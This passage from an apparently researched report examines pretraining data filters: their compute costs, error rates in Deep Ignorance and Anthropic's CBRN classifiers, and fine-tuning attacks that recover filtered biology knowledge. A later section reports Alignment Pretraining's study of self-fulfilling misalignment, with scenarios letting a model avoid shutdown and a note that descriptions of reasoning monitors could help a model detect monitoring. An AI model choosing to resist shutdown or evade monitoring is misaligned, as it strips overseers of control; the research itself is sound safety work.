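The extra classifiers need not add much compute. Two of the three use the same unmodified embedding model, so one pass through it can serve both, and fastText adds almost nothing. At FineWeb-Edu's measured speed, scoring the 4.4 trillion tokens of original text in the final dataset would take about 1,800 GPU-hours. Checking what the scores meant took roughly 50 times as much compute. The team continued training a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model for 50 billion tokens with each of the 20 groups in turn, which comes to about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOPs by the 6ND rule.

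A single quality score is useful for only one purpose. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) instead labels every document in its 24-trillion-token corpus using a taxonomy. To build a math corpus, a developer would normally train a math classifier, run it, inspect the output, improve the training examples and start again. With stored labels, the developer can select documents by label, which takes hours to days according to the paper.

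The labels come from EAI-Distill-0.5b, a distilled model with half a billion parameters. Running it over all 24 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, seven times the figure for FineWeb-Edu. At the same efficiency, this would take roughly 44,000 H100-hours, or longer if the model generates its labels token by token. That much compute is a serious expense for a university, but it is only 0.25% of the FLOPs used to train DeepSeek's larger model, and later projects can reuse the labels.

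### How the same kind of work can cost thousands of times more

These low costs depend on efficient hardware and software. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of not having them. Its tool is meant to identify text written by language models, rather than to judge quality. It uses two word statistics and three small language models totaling 278 million parameters. Each model measures how predictable a document is, and the tool checks how much the three disagree, on the assumption that they disagree less about machine-written text.

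The team ran the panel on a single processor core, one document at a time, and cut each document to 256 tokens. This took between 3,674 and 7,047 core-hours per billion tokens. The range is wide because other work slowed the machine during one of the two runs. FineWeb-Edu's classifier took 0.4 GPU-hours for the same amount of text, so the panel took at least 9,000 times as many hours. The panel has only about two and a half times as many parameters, so nearly all of the difference comes from the hardware and from processing documents one at a time instead of in batches.

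A core-hour is much cheaper than a GPU-hour, but even if it costs a fiftieth as much, the panel would still be around 200 times as expensive per token. The panel would need at least 55 million core-hours to score a corpus the size of FineWeb. Myakala and colleagues call their measurement an upper bound for a naive setup and didn't have a GPU to test a better one.

They also tried a multi-stage pipeline that computed word statistics first and ran the panel only on the borderline parts of the corpus. The word statistics took at most 2.6 core-hours per billion tokens, which is negligible compared with the panel. But this stage escalated 37.6% of the text, so the pipeline saved only about 62% of the compute. The first stage could have saved more only by escalating less text. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter, which escalated 8.4% of documents, would have saved about 92% if those documents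 were of average length.

### The price of a wrongly deleted page

The quality filters in this section delete most of the text they score, including a lot of good text, yet models trained on the remainder improve. This makes sense when good text is plentiful, because other good pages replace the deleted ones. In Li and colleagues' tests with 6.9-billion-parameter models, training needed only 138 billion of the 7.85 trillion available tokens, or less than 2%. Keeping the top 10% of documents gave a score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%.

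Longer training runs use up the high-quality text. Su and colleagues estimate that after near-duplicates are removed, DCLM-Baseline has only about 1 trillion tokens and FineWeb-Edu 0.2 trillion. A developer training on 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat the same text many times, and Su and colleagues cite earlier research that found diminishing returns after about four passes.

Mohri and colleagues studied this situation by limiting the text and letting compute grow. Their sample of Common Crawl held 670 million tokens. The mildest of their five filters, which requires a few common English words, kept 50% of the tokens. A filter against repetition kept 45%, and one for English kept 28%. The other two were the simple rules behind DCLM-Baseline and its full pipeline, which keep 13% and 2.1%, as noted earlier. For each dataset D, they looked for the lowest loss that any model size M and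 number of training steps N could reach:

L*(D) = minimum over M and N of the loss after training on D

The loss measures how badly a model predicts new text, in this case from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts. All three are cleaner than the raw web, so testing on them should, if anything, favor the filters.

With little compute, the unfiltered sample was the worst of the six datasets. A model with 15 million parameters looked as if it would never do better on it than on the four milder filtered versions, however long it trained. The order reversed for models with at least 330 million parameters. The DCLM version held only 14 million tokens, arguably too few for a fair test, but the unfiltered sample still gave better results when the team repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM text.

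Large models could even learn from text that looks worthless. The team added web documents with their words in random order, up to eight times as much as the original sample. The 330-million-parameter model ended up better with the scrambled text than without it at every ratio except the highest, where it was still improving when training stopped. A scrambled page about France still contains "Paris" and "capital", so a model can learn something from it.

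Bigger collections of text need more training before the filter stops helping. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over 670 million unfiltered tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. The team extended these trends to all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's raw pool, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the data. Both methods gave the roughly 10^30 FLOPs mentioned earlier, some 2,000 times the team's estimate for the largest current training runs.

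The direction is convincing, but the number is a rough guess because it extrapolates a trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any the team tested. It also compares the raw web only with the simple rules, not with a trained classifier.

How much a harm filter's false positives hurt the model depends on how scarce text is. Suppose a filter wrongly deletes 1% of a 30-trillion-token corpus, or 300 billion tokens. If the deleted pages are a random mix, the developer can replace them or repeat a little more of the rest, and the model will hardly change. As training runs come closer to using all the available text, each deleted page matters slightly more. Mistakes concentrated in one subject, such as microbiology, are harder to make up for, because pages on other subjects can't replace the deleted ones.

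The experiments don't show that developers should stop filtering out dangerous text. Even the mildest of the five filters removed half the tokens, while a well-aimed weapons filter would remove far less. The two kinds of filter also have different goals, and a simple theory that Mohri and colleagues offer shows why that matters. In the theory, a large model answers a question by a vote among similar training examples. Let p be the share of the vote for the correct answer. If a filter keeps a fraction a of the correct examples and a fraction b of the wrong ones, the new share is

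p′ = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

Filtering raises the share of correct examples whenever it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong ones than of the correct ones, but it can't help much if that share is already high. If 95% of the examples are correct and the filter keeps 10% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, the share rises only to 97%, and the filter discards about 90% of the text. In a small check of pages on topics such as astronomy and genetics, the team found far more that supported the correct answer to a test question than contradicted it.

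A developer who removes weapons text wants the model to get certain questions wrong or not know the answer, so a large model's ability to learn from bad text is a problem. A garbled forum post that contains a correct step for making a pathogen more dangerous would get a low quality score, but a large enough model might still learn the step from it. False negatives could therefore do more harm as models grow, even while quality filters become less useful.

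## A two-stage biology filter: Deep Ignorance

A quality filter only has to improve the average quality of the data, so it can discard some good pages and keep some bad ones. A filter meant to keep a model from learning about a subject has to catch nearly all of the relevant text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues built such a filter for biology and reported how much compute it used and some of its error rates. They also trained models from scratch with and without it, so we can see how its mistakes affected a model.

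The filter targeted what the team calls proxy knowledge, rather than weapons instructions. Proxy knowledge is published research in fields such as virology that somebody would need to understand before attempting anything dangerous. WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test written by experts, measures this knowledge with questions such as which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The test's makers also collected 24,453 papers that contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 general biology papers, and the team built its filter from these two collections.

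### The word list

The team set aside some of the proxy papers for testing and used the other 15,231 to make a blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B listed the specialized terms in each paper, then judged each term separately for relevance to biological risk. Finally, the team kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in proxy papers, to exclude those too common in general biology. This left 6,178 terms.

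A term can pass the 40% rule even if it appears more often in harmless papers than in proxy papers. A published sample of the list includes "phlebovirus" and "filoviruses", but also "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells. To avoid flagging too many harmless documents, the filter flags a document only if it contains at least two terms. It flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the pretraining data, or about 34.5 million.

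### The classifier and its labels

The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a model with about 400 million parameters. The team fine-tuned it to read a document and give the probability that it contains proxy knowledge. It learned from 198,184 labeled examples:

| | Proxy knowledge | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten papers | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labeled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
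| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The harmless papers were mostly general biology, with some on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law.

A classifier trained only on papers might learn to recognize the format of papers and miss the same facts in a lecture or a news story. The team therefore augmented the data by having a language model rewrite each proxy paper, and a sample of the harmless papers, as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. The team kept all versions of a paper on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that the classifier couldn't score well on the test by recognizing papers it had already seen in another form.

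The web pages came from the pretraining data. Llama labeled about 75,000 pages that the blocklist had flagged, with instructions to count borderline cases as proxy knowledge and to favor that label for technical text about COVID. It still gave only 11% of the pages that label. Web pages therefore make up less than a tenth of the classifier's positive examples, and the rest are papers or rewritten papers.

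ModernBERT can process up to 8,192 tokens at a time. Most web pages fit in one chunk, so the any-chunk rule described earlier mainly affects full-length papers and other long texts.

The threshold was 0.0105, far below the usual 0.5. At this setting the filter keeps a document only if the classifier gives every chunk an almost 99% probability of being harmless. The team chose 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the annealing data, the 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text on which the models finished their training. At 0.5 the filter would have removed 2.02% of the annealing documents instead of 4.96%. The team did not choose the threshold by weighing measured false positives against measured false negatives.

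### What the error rates cover

The blocklist's test set mixed papers, rewritten papers and web pages, with 10,809 proxy documents and 19,521 harmless ones. Together with the recall and precision given earlier (98.2% and 44.0%), that is enough to work out the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy knowledge | 10,616 | 193 | 10,809 |
| Harmless | 13,500 | 6,021 | 19,521 |

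Recall gives the first row. Dividing 10,616 by the precision gives about 24,100 flagged documents, of which about 13,500 were harmless, which is the 69% mentioned earlier.

O'Brien and colleagues also report results without the web pages, and the same calculation on those results gives 53%. Leaving out the web pages removes 6,637 harmless documents from the test set and lowers the number of false positives by almost exactly the same amount. The blocklist flagged practically all of these pages because the team had picked them from pages the blocklist had already flagged. About a third of the harmless documents in the full test set were therefore guaranteed to be false positives.

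The test's 69% false-positive rate therefore doesn't apply to the web, but Llama's labels allow a better estimate. If the 75,000 pages are typical of what the blocklist flags, and Llama judged them correctly, the blocklist's precision on the web is about 11%, much worse than the 44% in the test. Its false-positive rate on the web would then be about 7.5%.

The recall figure has the same flaw, and it's more worrying there. All of the proxy web pages in the test set had also come from pages the blocklist had flagged, so the blocklist couldn't miss any of them. The other proxy documents were papers from the collection that had supplied the blocklist's terms, or rewritten versions of those papers. A recall of 98% on such documents is unsurprising, and the test couldn't show how well the blocklist catches a forum post that explains a technique in everyday words.

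The published error table covers only the blocklist. The team didn't measure the accuracy of either stage on the actual corpus, because that would have required labeling many documents. They argue that recall must have been high enough because the trained models did so badly on WMDP-Bio, but concede that the false-positive rate was probably high too.

Llama's labels allow a rough check on the classifier. By those labels, flagged pages with proxy knowledge should make up a little under 1% of the pretraining documents (11% of 8.42%). With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter removed 0.94%, so the classifier selects about as many documents as Llama would, although not necessarily the same ones. If this also holds for the annealing data, more than half of what the filter removed there at the much lower threshold was harmless by Llama's standards.

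Deep Ignorance prints a dozen of the annealing documents that both stages flagged for removal, and some are clearly mistakes. One is a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that COVID cut short, and another is a news story about oil prices and the Omicron variant. The filter also removed a programmer's question about protecting compiled code and a set of French translation exercises that mentions drought monitoring. The team suspects that the classifier misclassified translation exercises because all of its training text was in English. A dozen examples can't establish an error rate, but they show that some false positives were about subjects far from the one the filter targets.

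### The compute bill

The 0.83% that filtering added to the training compute comes from 2.62 × 10^20 FLOPs of filtering and 3.14 × 10^22 of training. O'Brien and colleagues break the filtering down by job:

| Job | FLOPs | Share of the filtering bill |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling web pages with Llama | 4.45 × 10^19 | 17% |
| Generating rewritten papers | 1.33 × 10^20 | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10^18 | 2% |
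| Scoring the pretraining data | 6.92 × 10^19 | 27% |
| Scoring the annealing data | 7.77 × 10^18 | 3% |

Making the labels, in the first two rows, took about two thirds of the total. Producing some 90,000 rewritten papers took almost twice as much compute as scoring 34.5 million flagged documents. The language model that did the rewriting has about 175 times as many parameters as the classifier, and it had to read a paper and some worked examples before it wrote anything. (The paper's description of the method names a model with only 8 billion parameters for this job. The cost table and the appendix with the prompts both name the 70-billion one, and only that one fits the FLOP count without absurdly long documents.)

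The second-stage classifier used 6.92 × 10^19 FLOPs. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, that is enough to process about 88 billion tokens, or 17% of the pretraining data. The blocklist flagged only 8.4% of the documents, so the flagged ones must have been about twice as long as average. C4's word list was also most likely to catch long pages. A developer who estimates the second stage's compute from the share of documents flagged would underestimate it by about half.

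The FLOP count leaves out the human work. The WMDP datasets and tests, which also cover other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make, but Deep Ignorance used them for free. A developer filtering for a subject that has no such collection would have to pay experts to make one, and the compute would be a small part of the budget.

### From 0.83% of the FLOPs to 18% of the GPU-hours

In GPU-hours, as noted earlier, filtering cost up to 18% as much as training: 2,880 against 15,632.

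That 18% is better compared with the 0.25% of training FLOPs that scoring alone took, which makes the two ways of counting differ by a factor of about 75. The 0.83% also includes making the labels and training the classifier, which presumably happened before the run.

Keyword matching and idle time probably explain part of the gap. The classifier might also have run in 32-bit precision, since the team trained it that way. An H100 does 32-bit arithmetic much more slowly than the lower-precision arithmetic used to train the main model.

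The 2,880 GPU-hours are an upper bound, because this figure counts every GPU as in use from start to finish. A developer could match the keywords on cheap machines first and rent GPUs only for the classifier. At 100 trillion operations a second, which is less than a fifth of the training speed, scoring would take about 210 GPU-hours, or 1.4% of training. A well-run filter of this size probably needs close to that.

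At the earlier example rate of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the upper bound of 2,880 GPU-hours costs $7,200, compared with $39,000 for a training run.

### What filtering did to test scores

The main experiments compare an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. All three have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The "strong filter" uses only the blocklist and deletes every document with two or more blocklist terms. The "weak filter" does the same to the pretraining data but adds the classifier for the annealing data. Adding the classifier makes the filter weaker because it keeps documents that the blocklist alone would delete. The team also trained models with the two remaining filter combinations.

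Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP-Bio's questions right, where guessing would get 25%. To make the benchmark a better measure of biology knowledge, the team removed the 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The team also made a second version, a cloze test, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, so it can't compare them for clues. The general score averages four benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading.

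| Filter on pretraining data | Filter on annealing data | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Two-stage (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

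Filtering removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing on the cloze test, but only about half on the multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the remaining advantage comes from general skill at multiple-choice tests, which seems likely because the same models do so badly without the answer options.

The differences among the four filtered models are mostly too small to interpret. With around a thousand questions, chance can move a score by two or three points, and the team trained each model only once. The result is still useful, because adding the classifier to the pretraining stage let the developer keep many more documents without increasing the model's proxy knowledge by more than chance could explain.

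The general scores hardly changed either, even though the strong filter deleted nearly a tenth of the documents, perhaps nine in ten of them by mistake. The model was trained on a tiny part of the available web text, and the team replaced the deleted documents by repeating some of the remaining ones or, with the weak filter, by adding flagged documents that the classifier had approved. O'Brien and colleagues say they ended up more worried about filtering too little than too much.

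That conclusion is fair for general ability but less so for biology. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 44.9% to 43.2%. The team also tested high-school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with the filter's target. A biology filter is likely to do the most damage in those two subjects, which medical students would want a model to know.

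We also don't know how low the threshold needs to be. The team trained and released a model that used 0.5, which removes under 1% of the pretraining documents, but left it out of the main tests. If that model does as poorly on the filtered topics as the others, their very low threshold removed a lot of text unnecessarily. Anyone with a few GPUs could check this by testing the released model.

These models are also small and briefly trained, so the unfiltered one had learned little. Its cloze score was 36%, compared with 46% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that trained on far more text. A larger model learns more from each document, including those the filter misses, so a recall that was high enough here might be too low for a frontier model.

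### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and this usually removes safeguards quickly. Deep Ignorance attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the papers with proxy knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This is a demanding test because the WMDP-Bio questions came from those same papers.

The filtered models improved but stayed clearly below the unfiltered one. Deep Ignorance also compared them with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. A small amount of fine-tuning undid circuit breaking, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles with no special biology content. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not improve the filtered models, which had no hidden knowledge to recover.

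O'Brien and colleagues report that each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, about 0.2% of the compute used to train the model. Anyone with that much compute could also run the attack for longer. The paper acknowledges this, but its authors expect good data to be harder to get than compute, citing the $200,000 that WMDP cost. When they fine-tuned on the 80,000 annealing documents that their classifier had scored highest, the attack worked less well than with the same amount of text from the expert-chosen papers.

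This is only partly reassuring, because someone can use the same kind of classifier to collect such text for training, at the same low price, and many of the papers are public. The team chose not to release the documents that its filter removed, presumably for this reason.

A filtered model can also use information from its prompt that it didn't learn in training. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

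In 2025 the team downplayed this problem, arguing that a person with a search tool could read the paper without a model's help. The lead author, O'Brien, has since changed his mind. He writes (2026) that Deep Ignorance may have "painted a too rosy picture" and that filtering alone can't make open-weight models safe. AI agents now do so much of the work that they help him a lot even on tasks he already knows how to do, and they would presumably help an attacker in the same way. He worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. He mentions the Chinese developer Moonshot, which said it had filtered the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its results on its own private benchmarks seem weak to him.

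Cheap and rather inaccurate filtering still measurably kept a model from learning a subject, but these caveats affect how much that result is worth. Ignorance is one of several safeguards when users can reach a model only through the developer's servers, but it may be the only lasting one when the weights are public, and even then somebody can undo it by supplying the missing text.

### Filtering text about AI misbehavior

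O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. *Alignment Pretraining*, which shares an author with *Deep Ignorance* and uses that paper's unfiltered pretrained model as a baseline, tests something much closer to a tendency. It examines whether a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI becomes more likely to act treacherously, an effect the researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

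They selected documents with a two-part blocklist. One part matches general discussion of AI, and the other matches intelligent non-human characters described negatively, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data (the paper's name for the annealing stage). The researchers removed all the flagged documents and repeated some of the remaining ones to replace them.

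We can't infer the list's recall on the web from its recall on the researchers' own labeled documents. Its precision was surely low, since it's hard to believe that close to a tenth of general web text is about AI. So most of the 46.5 billion tokens the filter removed from the pretraining data were probably harmless and irrelevant.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. For example, a scenario might let the model avoid being shut down. They drew the scenarios from two groups of sources, and created extra training documents based on only one of them, the articles:

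| Training data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering made a difference that ignorance alone can't explain, because a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time. The filter's many false positives did little visible harm. After further training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven ability benchmarks, against 49% for the unfiltered one. But the researchers trained one model of each kind, and picking between two written options is very different from acting on a real opportunity.

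Adding about 5 billion tokens of stories about well-behaved AI worked much better than deleting nine times as much text, and doing both gave about the same result as adding the stories alone.

This helps explain why the target is so hard to define. A biology expert can read a paper and decide whether it contains a particular kind of knowledge. The vocabulary is distinctive, and a document that teaches a dangerous technique is a problem whatever its author thought of it. With AI misbehavior, the author's attitude and the story's ending may matter more than the topic. Many of the helpful stories describe an AI that considers doing harm and decides against it. A keyword filter would delete nearly all of them, because they mention deception, shutdown and power in almost every paragraph.

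It's also not obvious how an expert should label such documents. A safety paper that describes how a model deceived its testers might teach a future model to deceive, or it might teach it that developers regard deception as a failure. Reading the paper more carefully won't show which. That requires training models with and without such papers and comparing them, and each training run in Deep Ignorance took about 20,000 H100-hours. Until somebody makes that comparison, there are no correct labels to train a classifier on, and a false-positive rate for this target means little.

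The researchers still see a use for filtering when specific information is dangerous. Their example is a detailed description of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being monitored. This target is factual, much like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and an expert could label it in the same way.

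## Six classifiers for weapons-related text at Anthropic

*Deep Ignorance* tested one filter design at several strengths. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared several ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They scored the detectors on a test set, then trained models from scratch on filtered data, and found that the detector that did best on the test set made the filter worse.

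### How the detectors work

Chen and colleagues count six methods but list seven. They built five kinds of detector, two of them in two versions each.

The classifier that uses the least compute searches each document for terms on a CBRN list and scores it by density, the number of matches relative to length. Scoring by density avoids the bias that *Deep Ignorance*'s two-match rule has against long documents, but one dangerous page in a long book barely raises the book's score.

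The second classifier, fastText, needs more compute than the first but orders of magnitude less than the third, a small language model fine-tuned on labeled examples. DCLM used fastText to judge quality, while the Anthropic team trained it on labeled harmful and harmless documents. The small language model is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

The fourth classifier needs no training. The team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, a written description of harmful CBRN content and asked it to flag documents that contained such content. Anthropic calls this description a constitution. A second version used a constitution that focused on a different aspect of CBRN.

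The fifth compares two language models, an ordinary one and one specialized in harmful CBRN text:

harm score of a document = loss of the ordinary model − loss of the specialized model

The loss here is the average of −log(probability) over the document's tokens. Both models predict a pancake recipe easily, so the difference between their losses is close to zero. On a passage about weapons chemistry, the specialized model should do clearly better. If its loss is 2.2 and the other model's is 2.5, for example, it gives each token about 1.35 times as much probability on average (e^0.3), which adds up to very strong evidence over a thousand tokens.

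If one model gave the exact probability of every harmful document and the other gave the exact probability of every harmless one, no other detector could beat a threshold on the total difference. Real models' probabilities are far from exact. A model specialized on dangerous research papers also learns what papers look like in general, so it may assign higher probability to harmless papers too.

The team made one specialized model by fine-tuning on harmful documents. For the other, they put harmful documents in the prompt of a model without refusal training.

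The detectors compare as follows, from cheapest to most expensive:

| Detector | What it runs on | F1 score on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Density of named entities | Text search | Not tested |
| fastText | Table of words and word pairs | Below 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Small language model | 0.94 |
| Prompted classifier (two versions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 for the better version |
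| Loss difference (two versions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Below 0.94 |

Chen and colleagues rank the classifiers by compute but give no figures for it. The last two rows use the same large model, and the loss difference comes last here because it needs two passes through the text.

Scoring the whole corpus with a model as big as the one being trained adds a third to the training compute, and two passes add two thirds, according to the formula from the first section. The team thought Sonnet would take too much compute and chose the small fine-tuned classifier, which had performed almost as well.

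### A test set written by a language model

The team had no labeled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. For the harmless ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the harmful ones, a version of Sonnet without refusal training answered questions from WMDP, the set of tests that includes WMDP-Bio. They left the named-entity detector out of this test because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

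The F1 scores depend on how much of the test set is harmful. If half of it was harmful and the classifier was equally likely to misclassify either kind of document, an F1 score of 0.96 would mean four mistakes per hundred documents, and 0.94 would mean six. With the same 6% error rates on a corpus where one document in a thousand is harmful, the F1 score would be about 0.03.

The test was probably also too easy. Claude wrote every document as an answer to an exam question, and the harmless ones were about ordinary school and college science. A web corpus also contains news reports about chemical attacks, safety sheets for pesticides and histories of the Manhattan Project, which mention weapons without explaining how to make them. This test set seems to have had very few borderline documents, while the one in *Deep Ignorance* had far too many.

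Sonnet may have had an advantage too, since it wrote the test documents and then classified them.

### How a second stage undid the filter

Chen and colleagues trained models on the output of three filters. The first used the small classifier alone. The second added the named-entity list in parallel, so that either detector could flag a document. The third added the prompted Sonnet classifier as a second step. Using Sonnet only in the second step makes its cost manageable.

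The researchers judged each filter by how much it lowered the trained model's score on WMDP and how well it preserved the score on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. They had found that most of the unintended performance loss from an overly aggressive filter was on those chemistry and biology questions.

Adding the named-entity list did not consistently improve the filter, perhaps because the small classifier already caught most of the same documents. Adding Sonnet was counterproductive, since models trained on the output of the two-step filter did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

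The small increase could be chance, but the missing benefit is hard to reconcile with Sonnet's test score. An F1 score of 0.96 requires a recall of at least 92%, even with perfect precision. If Sonnet had performed this well on real documents at the same cutoff, it would have put back at most 8% of the harmful documents that the small classifier had caught, and most of the benefit would have remained. Sonnet must instead have put back most of the text that mattered.

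Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. They also suspect that harm is too nuanced to define in a prompt, but that a fine-tuned model can learn to recognize it from labeled examples.

Both explanations are plausible. A synthetic harmful document is about a dangerous question from beginning to end, while in a real corpus the fact that answers it might take up two sentences of a long review article on vaccines. A careful reader could reasonably say that the article doesn't violate a policy on weapons, but a model trained on it could still learn the fact and answer the WMDP question. If so, Sonnet may have followed its instructions quite well, but the instructions described the wrong thing to look for.

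The team also read some of the documents their classifier had flagged and found that they matched the intended target. This checked the classifier's precision, but the problem here was recall.

An accuracy score on synthetic text is therefore weak evidence about a filter, and even the ranking of two classifiers can be wrong. A gap between synthetic and real text also appears in less sensitive work. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) reports that a classifier of clients' needs scored 0.44 on real case notes after training on synthetic ones, compared with 0.53 after training on real notes. (These are F1 scores averaged over the categories.)

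Developers may discover filtering mistakes like this only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

Tests on real documents can do better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, compares four quality classifiers on web pages that Reflection had kept out of their training data. A language model decided which pages were good, and Reflection measured how often each classifier scored a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one. Reflection's classifier ranked 95% of these pairs correctly, compared with 85% for a fastText version trained on the same labels, 66% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 60% for DCLM's.

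Reflection then trained models on data chosen by each classifier and reports that the ranking held up. A developer using DCLM's classifier would need 35% more compute on average to match the results of Reflection's. The tests didn't fully agree, since DCLM's classifier did better than FineWeb-Edu's on a small set of hand-picked difficult pages. But quality is easier to test for than weapons knowledge, because a random sample of web pages contains plenty of good and bad ones.

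### What the filtered models lost

For their main result, Chen and colleagues used the small classifier alone. They trained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so it had as many documents as the unfiltered one, with new documents in place of the deleted ones. O'Brien and colleagues had repeated old documents instead.

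At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Random guessing gets 25%. The 33% reduction reported in the summary of the work is the drop in the model's advantage over guessing, from 8.7 points to 5.8. If each model guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer, the unfiltered one could answer about 12% of the questions and the filtered one about 8%.

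Filtering caused no significant drop in the other abilities they tested, which were chemistry and biology, general knowledge, math, code and prose. The math results were noisy, going up at some thresholds and down at others.

The drop on WMDP is about five times its combined uncertainty, so it is unlikely to be due to luck with the questions. The result shows that a filter can lower scores on dangerous science questions without noticeably lowering them on the ordinary science that MMLU covers. But the team chose both the filter and the threshold after seeing how models did on these benchmarks, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. The harmful test documents were also based on WMDP questions, so the team had picked a classifier partly for its ability to recognize answers to the questions they later used to judge the models.

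Even without filtering, the model had little dangerous knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe it only as medium-sized, and it scored 33.7%, well below the 46% that always picking the longest answer gets on WMDP-Bio, although the 46% covers only the biology questions. It is hard to predict from such a weak model how the same filter would affect a frontier model, which could learn more from whatever the filter missed.

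The filter in *Deep Ignorance* cut a model's advantage over guessing by about half on the paper's multiple-choice test. That result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the models and questions differ, but the thresholds may explain part of the gap. Anthropic's filter removed documents that scored above 0.939, while the threshold in *Deep Ignorance* was 0.0105. Scores from different classifiers can mean different things, but Anthropic's setting looks far more permissive. Chen and colleagues don't report how much text Anthropic's filter removed, so we can't confirm this.

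They also left open whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge. The language models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted this fairly well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested filtering on protein models, which learn from biological data instead of ordinary text. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), AISI reports that filtering was effective and selective, but that the protection didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning. A filter's durability therefore has to be tested for each kind of model.

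For future work, Chen and colleagues suggest using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributes to a particular answer from a model. A filter could then remove the documents that most improve the model's score on dangerous questions, even if they don't look dangerous. It could catch the review article on vaccines that a prompted classifier would let through.

### What developers disclose about their own filters

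OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection mention pretraining filters in public documents for four recent models or model families. None of these documents gives the compute cost or error rates of a filter for harmful text.

OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss* model card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. Reusing them saves the cost of building a new classifier, which was most of the cost of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, but the card doesn't state how accurate the GPT-4o filters were.

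*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a companion paper on the same models, reports that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. This is imprecise, since halving a dataset at random removes the same proportion of harmless and dangerous biology. It also leaves about half of the dangerous documents, so knowledge that appears in many documents would probably remain.

Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective. They add that it is hard to tell why filters succeed or fail, because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much compute the filtering took. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), Stella Biderman, who heads the nonprofit lab EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, called the big AI companies "incredibly secretive", which she attributed to competition and worries about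 copyright.

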